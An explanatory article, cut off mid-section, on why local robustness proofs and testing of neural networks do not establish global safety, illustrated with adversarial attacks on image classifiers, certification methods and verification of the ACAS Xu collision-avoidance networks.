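# When Local Robustness Guarantees Mislead About Global Safety in AI Systems

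## What local and global safety claims say

Safety claims about an AI system can be local or global. A local claim covers inputs, policies or changes close to a given starting point, such as near copies of a photograph or slight variations on a strategy. A global claim covers every input, policy or change that the system could meet in a stated domain. People who deploy an AI system, or live with its effects, mostly need global claims, but researchers can mostly prove or test only local ones, so people often rely on a local result in place of a global one. Sometimes nothing goes wrong, but in other cases the system fails badly outside the small region that researchers checked, even though the local result is still true.

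Official definitions of robustness tend to be global. The International Organization for Standardization, as cited by Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, defines it as the degree to which an AI system can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Verification work is much narrower in practice, and most of it examines a network's behaviour around one reference input, according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

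### Classifiers, gradients and attacks

Much of the vocabulary comes from image classification. An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as ship or deer. Most are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Engineers fit a network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to labelled examples. The network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used throughout this literature, has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional cube.

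The loss measures how badly the network's scores fit the right answer. Its gradient with respect to the image is a list of 784 slopes, one per pixel, each showing how fast the loss changes as that pixel brightens. Training uses the slopes for the parameters to adjust them and lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the pixel slopes to change the image and raise the loss.

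Such an attack produces an adversarial example, which is an input made to cause an error, often by slightly changing a normal input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. For one small digit-recognition network, changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

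Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a weighted sum is enough to explain why small changes to an image can fool a network. Suppose a score adds up n pixels, each multiplied by a weight, and the average size of a weight is m. If every pixel moves by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.1 and 784 pixels, that is 78.4m. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and for weights of roughly equal size the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or 2.8m, which is 28 times smaller. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they are close enough to linear that a single step along the signs of the slopes can cause many errors. With ε = 0.25, one of the MNIST networks in the paper misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way.

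Whether a change is "small" depends on the measure of distance. The most common measure is the largest change to any single pixel. A norm ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all inputs within ε of x, which under this measure is a cube with sides of length 2ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, searches inside such a ball. It starts at a random point of the ball and computes the gradient of the loss there. It then moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, the projection puts it back at the nearest allowed value. In symbols, with Π for the projection and y for the correct label:

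x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(gradient of loss at x(t), y) ]

The attack repeats this until the loss stops rising. It can then restart from another random point, and the attacker keeps the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 such restarts around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

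### One quantifier apart

Write f(x) for the class that a classifier returns on x. Local robustness at x is the statement:

*for every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) = f(x).*

The corresponding global statement is:

*for every x, and for every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) = f(x).*

The local statement applies to one specific image, x, and the global statement differs only in applying to every x in the domain. Proving local robustness at 10,000 images does not prove the global statement unless some further fact connects those images to the rest of the domain.

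Read literally, the global statement is also too strong. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that no classifier on real-valued inputs satisfies it unless the classifier gives every input the same class. On a straight line between two inputs of different classes, the answer must change somewhere, and points on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together. Their smallest example has one input feature and five training points, all of which the classifier gets right. Its answer changes at about 0.6946, and the nearest training point is 0.7. Checking only the training points would therefore show the classifier to be robust for every radius below 0.0054, although at the boundary it is not robust for any radius. A usable global claim has to allow for such boundaries, for example by letting the classifier abstain near them.

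Neither statement requires the classifier to be correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that when a classifier is confidently wrong about an image, a proof of robustness around that image guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the ball. The usual score, robust accuracy, therefore counts an image only when the classifier is right about it and robust around it.

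Quantifiers also affect how hard a property is to check. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) compares robustness with the question of whether a network has a backdoor, meaning that there is a trigger pattern such that, for every input, adding the trigger produces bad behaviour. For triggers built from a finite set of values, Wurm proved that this problem lies one level above robustness in the standard hierarchy of computational difficulty. No polynomial number of robustness checks can settle it unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt. So some global properties can't be verified efficiently by combining local checks, even if every check is exact.

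### Regions, steps and deviations

Writers use "local" in three senses, and an argument can switch between them without anyone noticing. The word may describe the region that a claim covers. A proof that a classifier gives one answer throughout a norm ball is local in this sense, even though it covers every point in the ball and involves no step-by-step search. "Local" may also describe the steps that a search takes. PGD is a local search because it follows slopes from wherever it starts, and it would still be one if the ball grew to fill the whole cube. In game theory, the word describes the deviations that an equilibrium rules out. No player gains by a small change of strategy at a local equilibrium, or by any change at a global one.

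A payoff with one variable is enough to show all of this:

g(y) = −y² + y⁴, for y from −2 to 2.

Near zero the squared term dominates, so the payoff −y² + y⁴ falls on both sides of y = 0. Farther out the fourth power dominates and the payoff rises. The slope, −2y + 4y³, is zero at y = 0 and at y = ±0.707. At y = 0.5 the slope is −0.5, so gradient ascent that moves by a tenth of the slope at each step goes from 0.5 to 0.45, then to about 0.40, and on towards y = 0, where the payoff is 0. With small steps, every start within 0.707 of zero leads to the same place. At y = 0.8 the slope is positive, so a search that starts there climbs to the edge of the interval at y = 2, where the payoff is −4 + 16 = 12.

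Someone who has never looked at y = 2 can still make several true statements about y = 0. The statement that no point within a distance of 1 has a payoff above 0 describes a region. The statement that gradient ascent from anywhere in the middle stretch finds nothing better describes the result of a search that could use the entire interval. A player at y = 0 is also in a local equilibrium, because no change of strategy smaller than 1 brings a gain, but staying there means giving up a payoff of 12.

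Random restarts solve the problem in this example. About 65% of the interval lies outside the middle stretch, so ten random starts would all miss the better payoff only about three times in 100,000. But restarts help in proportion to the size of the region from which a search climbs to the better point. If that region made up a millionth of the space, even 100,000 random starts would have only about a 10% chance of landing in it.

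### How much of the space the checks cover

Suppose someone proves local robustness at radius 0.1 for 10,000 MNIST images. Each ball is a cube with sides of 0.2, so it takes up at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the input cube, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. All 10,000 together fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴. Even at radius 0.4, which is too large to count as a small change, the total is at most about 10⁻⁷².

These numbers are correct but should carry very little weight, because a point picked uniformly from the cube looks like grey static, which people rarely feed to a digit reader except on purpose. Real images occupy a tiny part of the cube, and *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) presents evidence that image datasets have extremely low-dimensional structure. Judged by volume, any feasible set of small balls would look inadequate, even one that covered every input the system would receive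 in use.

Distances between real images are a fairer test of how much a local result covers, and it still covers little. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far each MNIST test image lies from its nearest neighbour in the test set. The closest pair is 0.33 apart. A ball of radius 0.1 around one test image therefore contains no other test image, and proofs for 9,999 of them would leave the last one uncovered. They acknowledge that such checks guarantee nothing about unseen balls, but defend them as a way to compare networks. The usual attack radius is also small enough that a classifier can, in principle, be both correct and robust at all the images in the datasets that *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examines. Images of different classes in those datasets lie three to seven times that radius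 apart, except for a few noisy examples.

Random testing is another way to support a global claim. If a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n independent tests find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators expect the same calculation for a side effect that no trial patient had. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.0003. The tests therefore do not rule out 300,000 failures in a billion uses, though the true number may be zero.

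Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the daily traffic of deployed language models in the billions. Clean results are still evidence of safety, but Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that their strength depends on how rare the harm is. If a harm would occur once in 100 prompts, 299 clean prompts keep the risk of wrongly certifying the system below 5%. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials shift the odds between a given rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two.

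The bound also depends on where the tests come from. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give developers a rule for ending testing once the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is low enough. The rule targets the distribution of real use rather than even coverage of all inputs, which is sensible for ordinary users. But an attacker does not choose inputs at random, and the digit network that made no errors under random noise could be made to fail by a small change to any training image.

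### When local evidence is enough

Some local results do settle the global question, because a known property of the problem, such as concavity, links nearby points to distant ones. A payoff is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Suppose a search over a convex set stops at a local maximum, and a better point exists far away. The line from the maximum to the better point rises from the start, and the graph lies on or above that line, so there must also be a better point right next to the maximum, which contradicts its being a local maximum. If the toy payoff were −y² alone, stopping at y = 0 would prove that no better point exists. This argument does not apply to attacks on a neural network, because the loss that the attacker tries to increase is not concave.

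A limit on steepness can also let checks at a grid of points prove a claim about every input. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose a safety score has this property, a positive score means safe, and every possible input lies within h of some grid point. If the score exceeds L × h at every grid point, it is positive everywhere, because it cannot fall to zero between them. On the toy payoff, nine checks spaced half a unit apart find a highest value of 12, at two of the points. The slope never exceeds 28, so no y has a payoff above 12 + 28 × 0.25 = 19.

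The number of checks grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With inputs from 0 to 1 and h = 0.1, a grid needs five values per dimension. A system with five inputs needs 3,125 checks, which a laptop can do in moments, but one MNIST image needs 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Ordinary trained networks are usually even harder to check, because a larger L requires either a finer grid or a wider safety margin at every point, and Brau and colleagues note that the low-compute way of estimating L gives a value far above the true one.

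## Image classifiers certified inside a small region

When PGD finds no error near an image, a stronger attack may still find one, and researchers have repeatedly broken one another's defences this way. A certificate rules this out within one norm ball by proving that the classifier returns the same class everywhere inside it. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) presents certification as the way out of a "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. The proofs have held up, but attackers still got around them because people had assumed they guaranteed more than they did.

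### Two ways to compute a certificate

Interval bound propagation replaces each value the network computes with a range. If each pixel can move by up to ε, each input is a range, and so are the weighted sums in the first layer. The ranges carry through the layers until every class score has a lower and an upper bound. If the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class, no change of up to ε per pixel can alter the prediction.

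*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) includes a network small enough that its output bounds can be computed by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units that compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). The output is their sum. At (0.5, 0.5), the output is 1. If each input can move by up to 0.5, both range from 0 to 1. The first unit then lies between 0 and 2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two units' intervals gives an output between 0 and 3.

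The true range is only 0 to 2. The first unit reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then the second unit is 0, but interval arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same inputs. If a rival class had a fixed score of 2.5, it would have the higher score at every point of the square, yet the method would still not produce a certificate. With a radius of 0.1, the computed range is 0.8 to 1.4 and the true range is 0.8 to 1.2, so the overestimate shrinks as the radius does.

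These errors can lead to a refused certificate but never to a false one. They can build up over many layers, so developers usually train the network to keep its bounds tight. Exact methods avoid the overestimates, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Mangal and colleagues cite exact and near-exact checks that could take five minutes per image on a small network and still settled at most about 80% of the cases.

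Randomized smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common class. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, give the certified radius as:

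R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)), or about 0.64.

The formula works because moving the image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. If the image moves by a distance d, the winner's share of the vote can fall from Φ(1.28) to no lower than Φ(1.28 − d/σ). At d = 0.64, this lower limit is Φ(0), or 50%, and the runner-up can tie.

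Distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A radius of 0.64 allows one pixel to change by 0.64, or all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to change by 0.023 each. The certificate covers the vote, not the underlying network, and it holds only with high probability because the user estimates p_A and p_B by sampling. It is also slow to compute. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) report in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that it takes about ten hours to certify the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

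Either kind of proof usually treats the network as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 to 0.3 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.6. When two class scores are almost tied, a difference this small can decide the class, so an input inside a certified ball may still get a different answer on real hardware. Verifiers that allow for this round every bound outwards.

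In 2021, Leino and colleagues proved a robust accuracy of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, with a network that classified 77.0% of the unaltered images correctly. Their method could not certify any images for a network with ordinary training. Mangal and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best proven scores on benchmarks like this one had risen by more than half within a few years, and that certification had become possible on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. But a radius of 36/255 is tiny, since a change of that size spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each colour value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

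### Digits that change while the answer stays the same

Classifiers can be certified at much larger radii on MNIST. In 2019 Huan Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a method that uses interval bounds and proved that it kept the correct label on at least 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Many researchers considered robust digit recognition close to solved.

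Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked the model by changing the digit an image showed while the model's answer stayed the same. They started from a test image, such as a 1, and searched the training set for digits that a 1 can easily be turned into, such as a 7 or a 4. They rotated, shifted and resized these candidates slightly, picked the version closest to the original, and moved each pixel of the original towards it by no more than 0.4. This method needs no access to any classifier. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

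Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed in with untouched ones. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. By that standard, 37 of the 100 automated changes and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

The certified model's answer matched the original label on 96% of the full set of 100 automated images. It matched the people's answer on only 63%, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. On the handmade images, it matched the people's answer 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

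These percentages depend more on the images than on this model. People changed their minds about 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so any model that kept its old answer on every image would also score 63% and 12%. For most of these images, the certificate guarantees that the model keeps its old answer.

Tramèr and colleagues found that an undefended network did better on successful changes of up to 0.4. Its answer matched the new digit 51% of the time, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS, a defence with a measured robust accuracy of 60% at that radius. These figures are rough because the comparison uses only a few dozen images, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. The team trained a series of models against PGD attacks of increasing radius, and the models trained at larger radii matched people's answers less often. A model trained at a radius of 0.2 already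 did worse than the undefended network on digits changed by 0.3.

Tramèr and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A model can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the digit has not changed, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the digit has changed. If ε* is the distance from an image to the nearest image that people would put in another class, a model that is robust at a radius above ε* must be wrong about that nearby image. A radius below ε* avoids this problem, but the model can still fail on more distant images that people would put in the original class.

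Shifting a 3 sideways by two pixels turns some pixels from black to white. This is almost the largest possible distance under this measure, yet people still read the image as a 3. A change of 0.4 per pixel can be enough to turn a digit into a different one, so any radius large enough to include the shifted 3 also includes the altered digit.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure good enough to solve this is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify digits perfectly by storing one labelled example of each of the ten digits and giving every new image the label of the nearest example, since that example would always be from the right class. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define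 such a distance as 0 between images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

The lemma rules out an easy way to find a perfect measure, but one could still choose a radius so small that no digit turns into another inside it. A certificate at that radius would be correct, though incomplete. Tramèr and colleagues are pessimistic about this option too, because they found that even models with a radius below 0.1 were more vulnerable to their altered digits than undefended models were.

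A model can ignore changes that matter and still pass the usual tests. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so this step removes most small changes and the classifier looks very robust. But it also removes a new stroke drawn in grey at 0.45, so if that stroke makes a 1 look like a 4 to a person, the network still receives a 1.

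The test set can't reveal this, because MNIST contains only centred, tidy digits. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good way to recognise an 8 in MNIST and remains so under changes of 0.4, although it should be of little use for handwritten digits in general. A model can rely on such clues and score well on both plain and certified accuracy. When the team added rotated and shifted digits to the training data, the models' answers matched people's more often, but the models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

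How far the result extends beyond digits depends on the radius. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii. For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which changes of 25/255 per colour value could reliably mislead people. Certified models at the time used radii of 2/255 or 8/255. The danger is greatest when researchers compete to certify the largest radius.

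### Wrong answers with their own certificates

A smaller radius does not stop an attacker who makes changes outside the certified ball. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) dropped the limit on distance and instead penalised changes that people would notice. Their Shadow Attack keeps a change smooth, limits how far it shifts the average colour, and alters the red, green and blue values together, so that pixels get lighter or darker without changing hue. The result can look like soft shading even though the change is large by any of the usual measures.

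One attack on a smoothed classifier used 400 noisy copies of the altered image and adjusted the alteration over 300 steps to push the copies towards the same wrong class. The certified radius grows with the share of copies in the winning class, so the attack also strengthens the certificate for the wrong answer.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Mean certified radius, natural images | Mean certified radius, attack images |
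|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack images were misclassified but had larger certified radii, on average, than the natural images at every noise level. A user who trusted answers with large radii would have trusted the attack images more. On ImageNet, the attack images had a larger average radius only at the lowest noise level, and then by 0.01. At the two higher levels their radii were much smaller, so a strict threshold would have caught many of them. To save computing time, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible target classes for each ImageNet image, and a fuller search might have found attack images with larger radii.

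They also attacked CIFAR-10 models certified with interval bounds. At a radius of 8/255, the larger models gave correct, certified labels to about 29% of natural images and wrong, certified labels to about 33% of the attack images.

The proofs held under both attacks. Zhang and colleagues had proved that their model's output stayed the same within 0.4 of most test images. Their 87% was a true lower bound on how often the output would match the original label, but readers took it as a lower bound on how often the model would be right. The two are equal only if the correct label also stays the same within that distance. The certificates in the Shadow Attack also correctly guaranteed that every image within a certain radius of the attack image would get the same class. A user might take such a certificate as a sign that nobody had tampered with the image, but the untampered original was outside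 that radius.

Cullen and colleagues argue that this is a general limit, since an image altered by an attacker can have a certificate as easily as a clean one can. They also show that certificates can help the attacker. If an image has a certified radius of 0.3, the attacker can skip the search for errors within that distance. Once the attacker reaches a misclassified image, its certificate shows how far the attacker can move back towards the original while keeping the wrong answer. This attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was over 10% smaller. Cullen and colleagues advise developers to keep certificates confidential, although certificates are supposed to reassure users.

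### The case for certifying anyway

Mangal and colleagues accept that attackers need not stay inside a norm ball, but still think certification is worth the effort. They treat robustness to tiny changes as a minimum requirement. If an imperceptible change can flip a classifier's answer, the classifier is relying on something unrelated to what the picture shows, and nobody should use it where safety matters.

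They also doubt that anyone could certify a classifier against all changes that preserve meaning, because nobody can formally define similar meaning. Developers could train a second network to detect whether two images show the same thing, but an attacker could fool both networks. A norm ball is a crude stand-in for similarity, but it is precise enough to support a proof.

Their main formal result assumes that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that the correct label never changes within ε of an image. Under these assumptions, a model's certified accuracy on ordinary images is a lower bound on its accuracy against any attack that changes images by at most ε, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks does not give this bound.

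The argument is sound, but each of the two failures violates one of its conditions. The altered digits violate the condition that the correct label stays the same within ε, at least for ε = 0.4 on MNIST. The Shadow Attack violates the limit on the size of the attacker's changes. A certificate is therefore good evidence when the radius is small enough to preserve the label and something restricts attackers to changes of that size. Nothing obvious restricts a person who uploads an image to a website in this way. A limit on the size of the change is much easier to defend for sensor noise.

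### Claims about every input

Certificates around test images also leave the rest of the input space uncovered, and no useful classifier can be robust at every input, because its predictions must change at the boundaries between classes. Leino and colleagues address this by letting the classifier abstain. They call a model globally robust at radius ε if it never assigns two different classes to inputs within ε of each other, though it may abstain on either input.

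Their models, called GloRo Nets, use a Lipschitz constant K_i for the score y_i of each class i. For an input whose winning class is j, the network computes one extra score:

abstain score = the largest value, over all other classes i, of y_i + (K_i + K_j) · ε

The abstain score is a rival class's score plus the most that score could rise and the most the winning score could fall within a distance ε. The network abstains unless the winning score is higher than the abstain score. Suppose the winning score is 5, ε is 0.3, and each class's score can change by at most K = 2 per unit of distance. A rival score of 3 gives an abstain score of 3 + (2 + 2) × 0.3 = 4.2, so the network returns the winning class. A rival score of 4 gives 5.2, so the network abstains.

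This check extends to every input if the network is built with ε/2 in the formula. Two inputs within ε of each other then cannot get different classes unless the network abstains on at least one of them. The point halfway between them lies within ε/2 of both, so if the network abstained on neither, the underlying classifier would have to give that point both classes, which is impossible.

Keeping K small is difficult. Leino and colleagues compute an upper limit on K by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input, and for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the product exceeds ten million. With a limit that large, the network would abstain on almost every input. During training they treat an abstention as a mistake, which pushes the network towards gentler slopes, and the limit for their own CIFAR-10 network was 15.8. They also prove that if one network can be certified on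 a set of images using the steepness near each image, some other network gives the same answers on those images and can be certified using a single limit for the whole space, though training may fail to find it.

Global robustness in this sense covers every input, including static and images that no camera would produce. But it compares each input only with its close neighbours, so it would not have stopped either of the attacks above. A globally robust model can keep an altered digit's original label, as robustness requires. It can also give a confident wrong answer to a Shadow Attack image, because a large change can move an image past the inputs on which the model abstains and into another class. A network that always abstains is also globally robust, so the guarantee is useful only if the network also scores well on real images.

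Other researchers exclude the boundary by looking only at confident answers. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence as the gap between the top score and the runner-up. They search for the smallest gap above which a given kind of change can never alter the class of any input. One experiment tested whether a black square of 3 by 3 pixels at the centre of an MNIST image could change a network's answer from 2 to 3. Their verifier found the exact threshold within its three-hour limit. Methods that checked samples of images put the threshold at about a third of its true value, so a user who relied on them would have trusted many answers that the black square could change.

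This kind of proof takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to follow two inputs through the network, and both can be anywhere in the input space. Athavale and colleagues reduce the computation by tracking the difference between the two runs directly, which gives tighter limits than computing a range for each run and subtracting. They also weaken the property. An earlier definition required that no small change to an input could change a confident answer. Theirs forbids only neighbouring inputs that get different answers, both with high confidence, which makes sense if people review the doubtful cases.

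The earlier tool handled networks with up to 15 hidden units, and the new one handled 500. The largest network recognises a person's activity, such as walking or standing, from 561 sensor readings. For changes of up to 0.001 per reading, on a scale from −1 to 1, the tool proved the property at every confidence level tested, from 0.6 upwards, in a few seconds each. For changes of up to 0.01, it proved the property at 0.9 and 0.99, reached no result within two hours at 0.7 and 0.8, and found a real violation at 0.6. Checking an aircraft advisory network with 300 hidden units took nearly two hours at the lowest confidence level, even over a restricted range of inputs.

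None of these networks classifies images, but the 817 test problems in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* include networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The paper's method splits hard problems into easier ones according to whether the difference between the two runs is positive or negative at a chosen unit. The method is approximate, so it may fail to prove a property that is true. As of 2026, proofs that cover every input work only for networks much smaller than those people use for photographs, which have millions of parameters.

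Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, certify networks of that size by dropping the requirement that the guarantee hold for every input. They draw a large random sample of images and record the network's confidence and each image's distance to the nearest error. For any confidence level, they take the smallest distance among images with at least that confidence. Their theorem bounds how often a new image with at least that confidence will have an error closer than this distance.

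The required sample size does not depend on the size of the images or the network, because each image counts only as a point on a two-dimensional chart. The stricter of the two settings required 989,534 images to establish, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of sufficiently confident answers break the limit, provided that at least 1% of all images reach the confidence level in question. The sample has to be this large because the guarantee covers all distances and confidence levels at once. For one distance and one confidence level fixed in advance, the simple 3/n rule would give a far lower failure rate with the same number of images.

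In 211 of 230 trials, fresh test images were consistent with the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, however, Blohm and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error with PGD, which can miss closer errors, so the recorded distances may be too large. For some of the MNIST networks they used a formal verifier instead, which took about four hours per run on the larger architecture.

The other weakness is that the sample has to come from the same distribution as the images in use. Blohm and colleagues did not have an unlimited supply of real images, so they made new ones by adding noise to existing ones. They prove that if the two distributions differ by Λ, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event, the limit on failures rises from ε/p to (ε + Λ)/(p − Λ). In the stricter setting, where ε is 0.0001 and p is 0.01, an attacker who supplies one image in a thousand can cause a difference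 of 0.001, which raises the limit from 1% to about 12%. At Λ = 0.01 there is no guarantee left.

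## Aircraft collision avoidance: checked networks in an unsafe system

Unlike an image classifier, a controller works in a closed loop, where its outputs change the world and therefore its later inputs. A sequence of outputs may end badly even if each one looks reasonable. The prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn away from other aircraft, had this problem. From 2017 on, researchers proved many properties of its neural networks, but in 2022 two researchers showed that the same networks could steer a drone into a collision.

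### A table squeezed into 45 networks

The rules of ACAS Xu began as a table that scored every possible turn in each of millions of situations. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries reduced it to just over two gigabytes, but it had to be under about 120 megabytes to fit on the older certified computers aboard aircraft.

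They trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so they divided the work among 45 small networks. The system chooses a network based on its previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (rounded to one of nine values).

Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the drone need not turn. The other four are turns: weak left and weak right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right at 3 degrees per second. Every second, the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

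Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with noisy sensors. The final networks had about 1.45 near misses per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table, so compression did not seem to reduce safety. They added that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state and suggested formal proofs as the next step.

### Proofs about one advisory

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) produced such proofs in *Reluplex*. Each hidden unit computes max(0, x), so it either passes its input on or returns zero. If we fix which of the two each unit does, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which standard software can solve quickly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The Reluplex algorithm starts with the linear equations and temporarily lets some units violate the max rule. It then corrects these units one at a time. If a unit keeps violating the rule,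 the algorithm splits the problem into two cases, but most units never required this split.

The team checked ten properties. Property 3 concerns a fast head-on encounter in which:

- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- the intruder is flying almost directly towards the drone, at 960 feet per second or more;
- the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more.

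For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the system has to advise a turn. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours total.

The proof is correct, but the turn would come too late. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second, before the next advisory is due. In that time, even a strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways. A near miss means passing within 500 feet, so two aircraft at the same altitude will have one whatever the network advises.

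The property also does not restrict the direction of the turn or what the system advises a second later. A network that alternated between left and right every second would satisfy it at every step, while the drone flew roughly straight ahead. Covering more inputs does not fix this. Property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, covers every distance, direction and speed in one network's operating range, whereas certificates for image classifiers cover tiny regions. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, and a proof would still have described only single decisions. Katz and colleagues knew this, and left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

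The single-run checks were still useful. The check of property 8 found an input where a network disagreed with the original table. This confirmed a fault that simulations had suggested, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together as a closed loop. Their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. The drone could fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200, the ranges used to train the networks. Every encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. Bak and Tran defined a collision as the two aircraft coming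 within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left.

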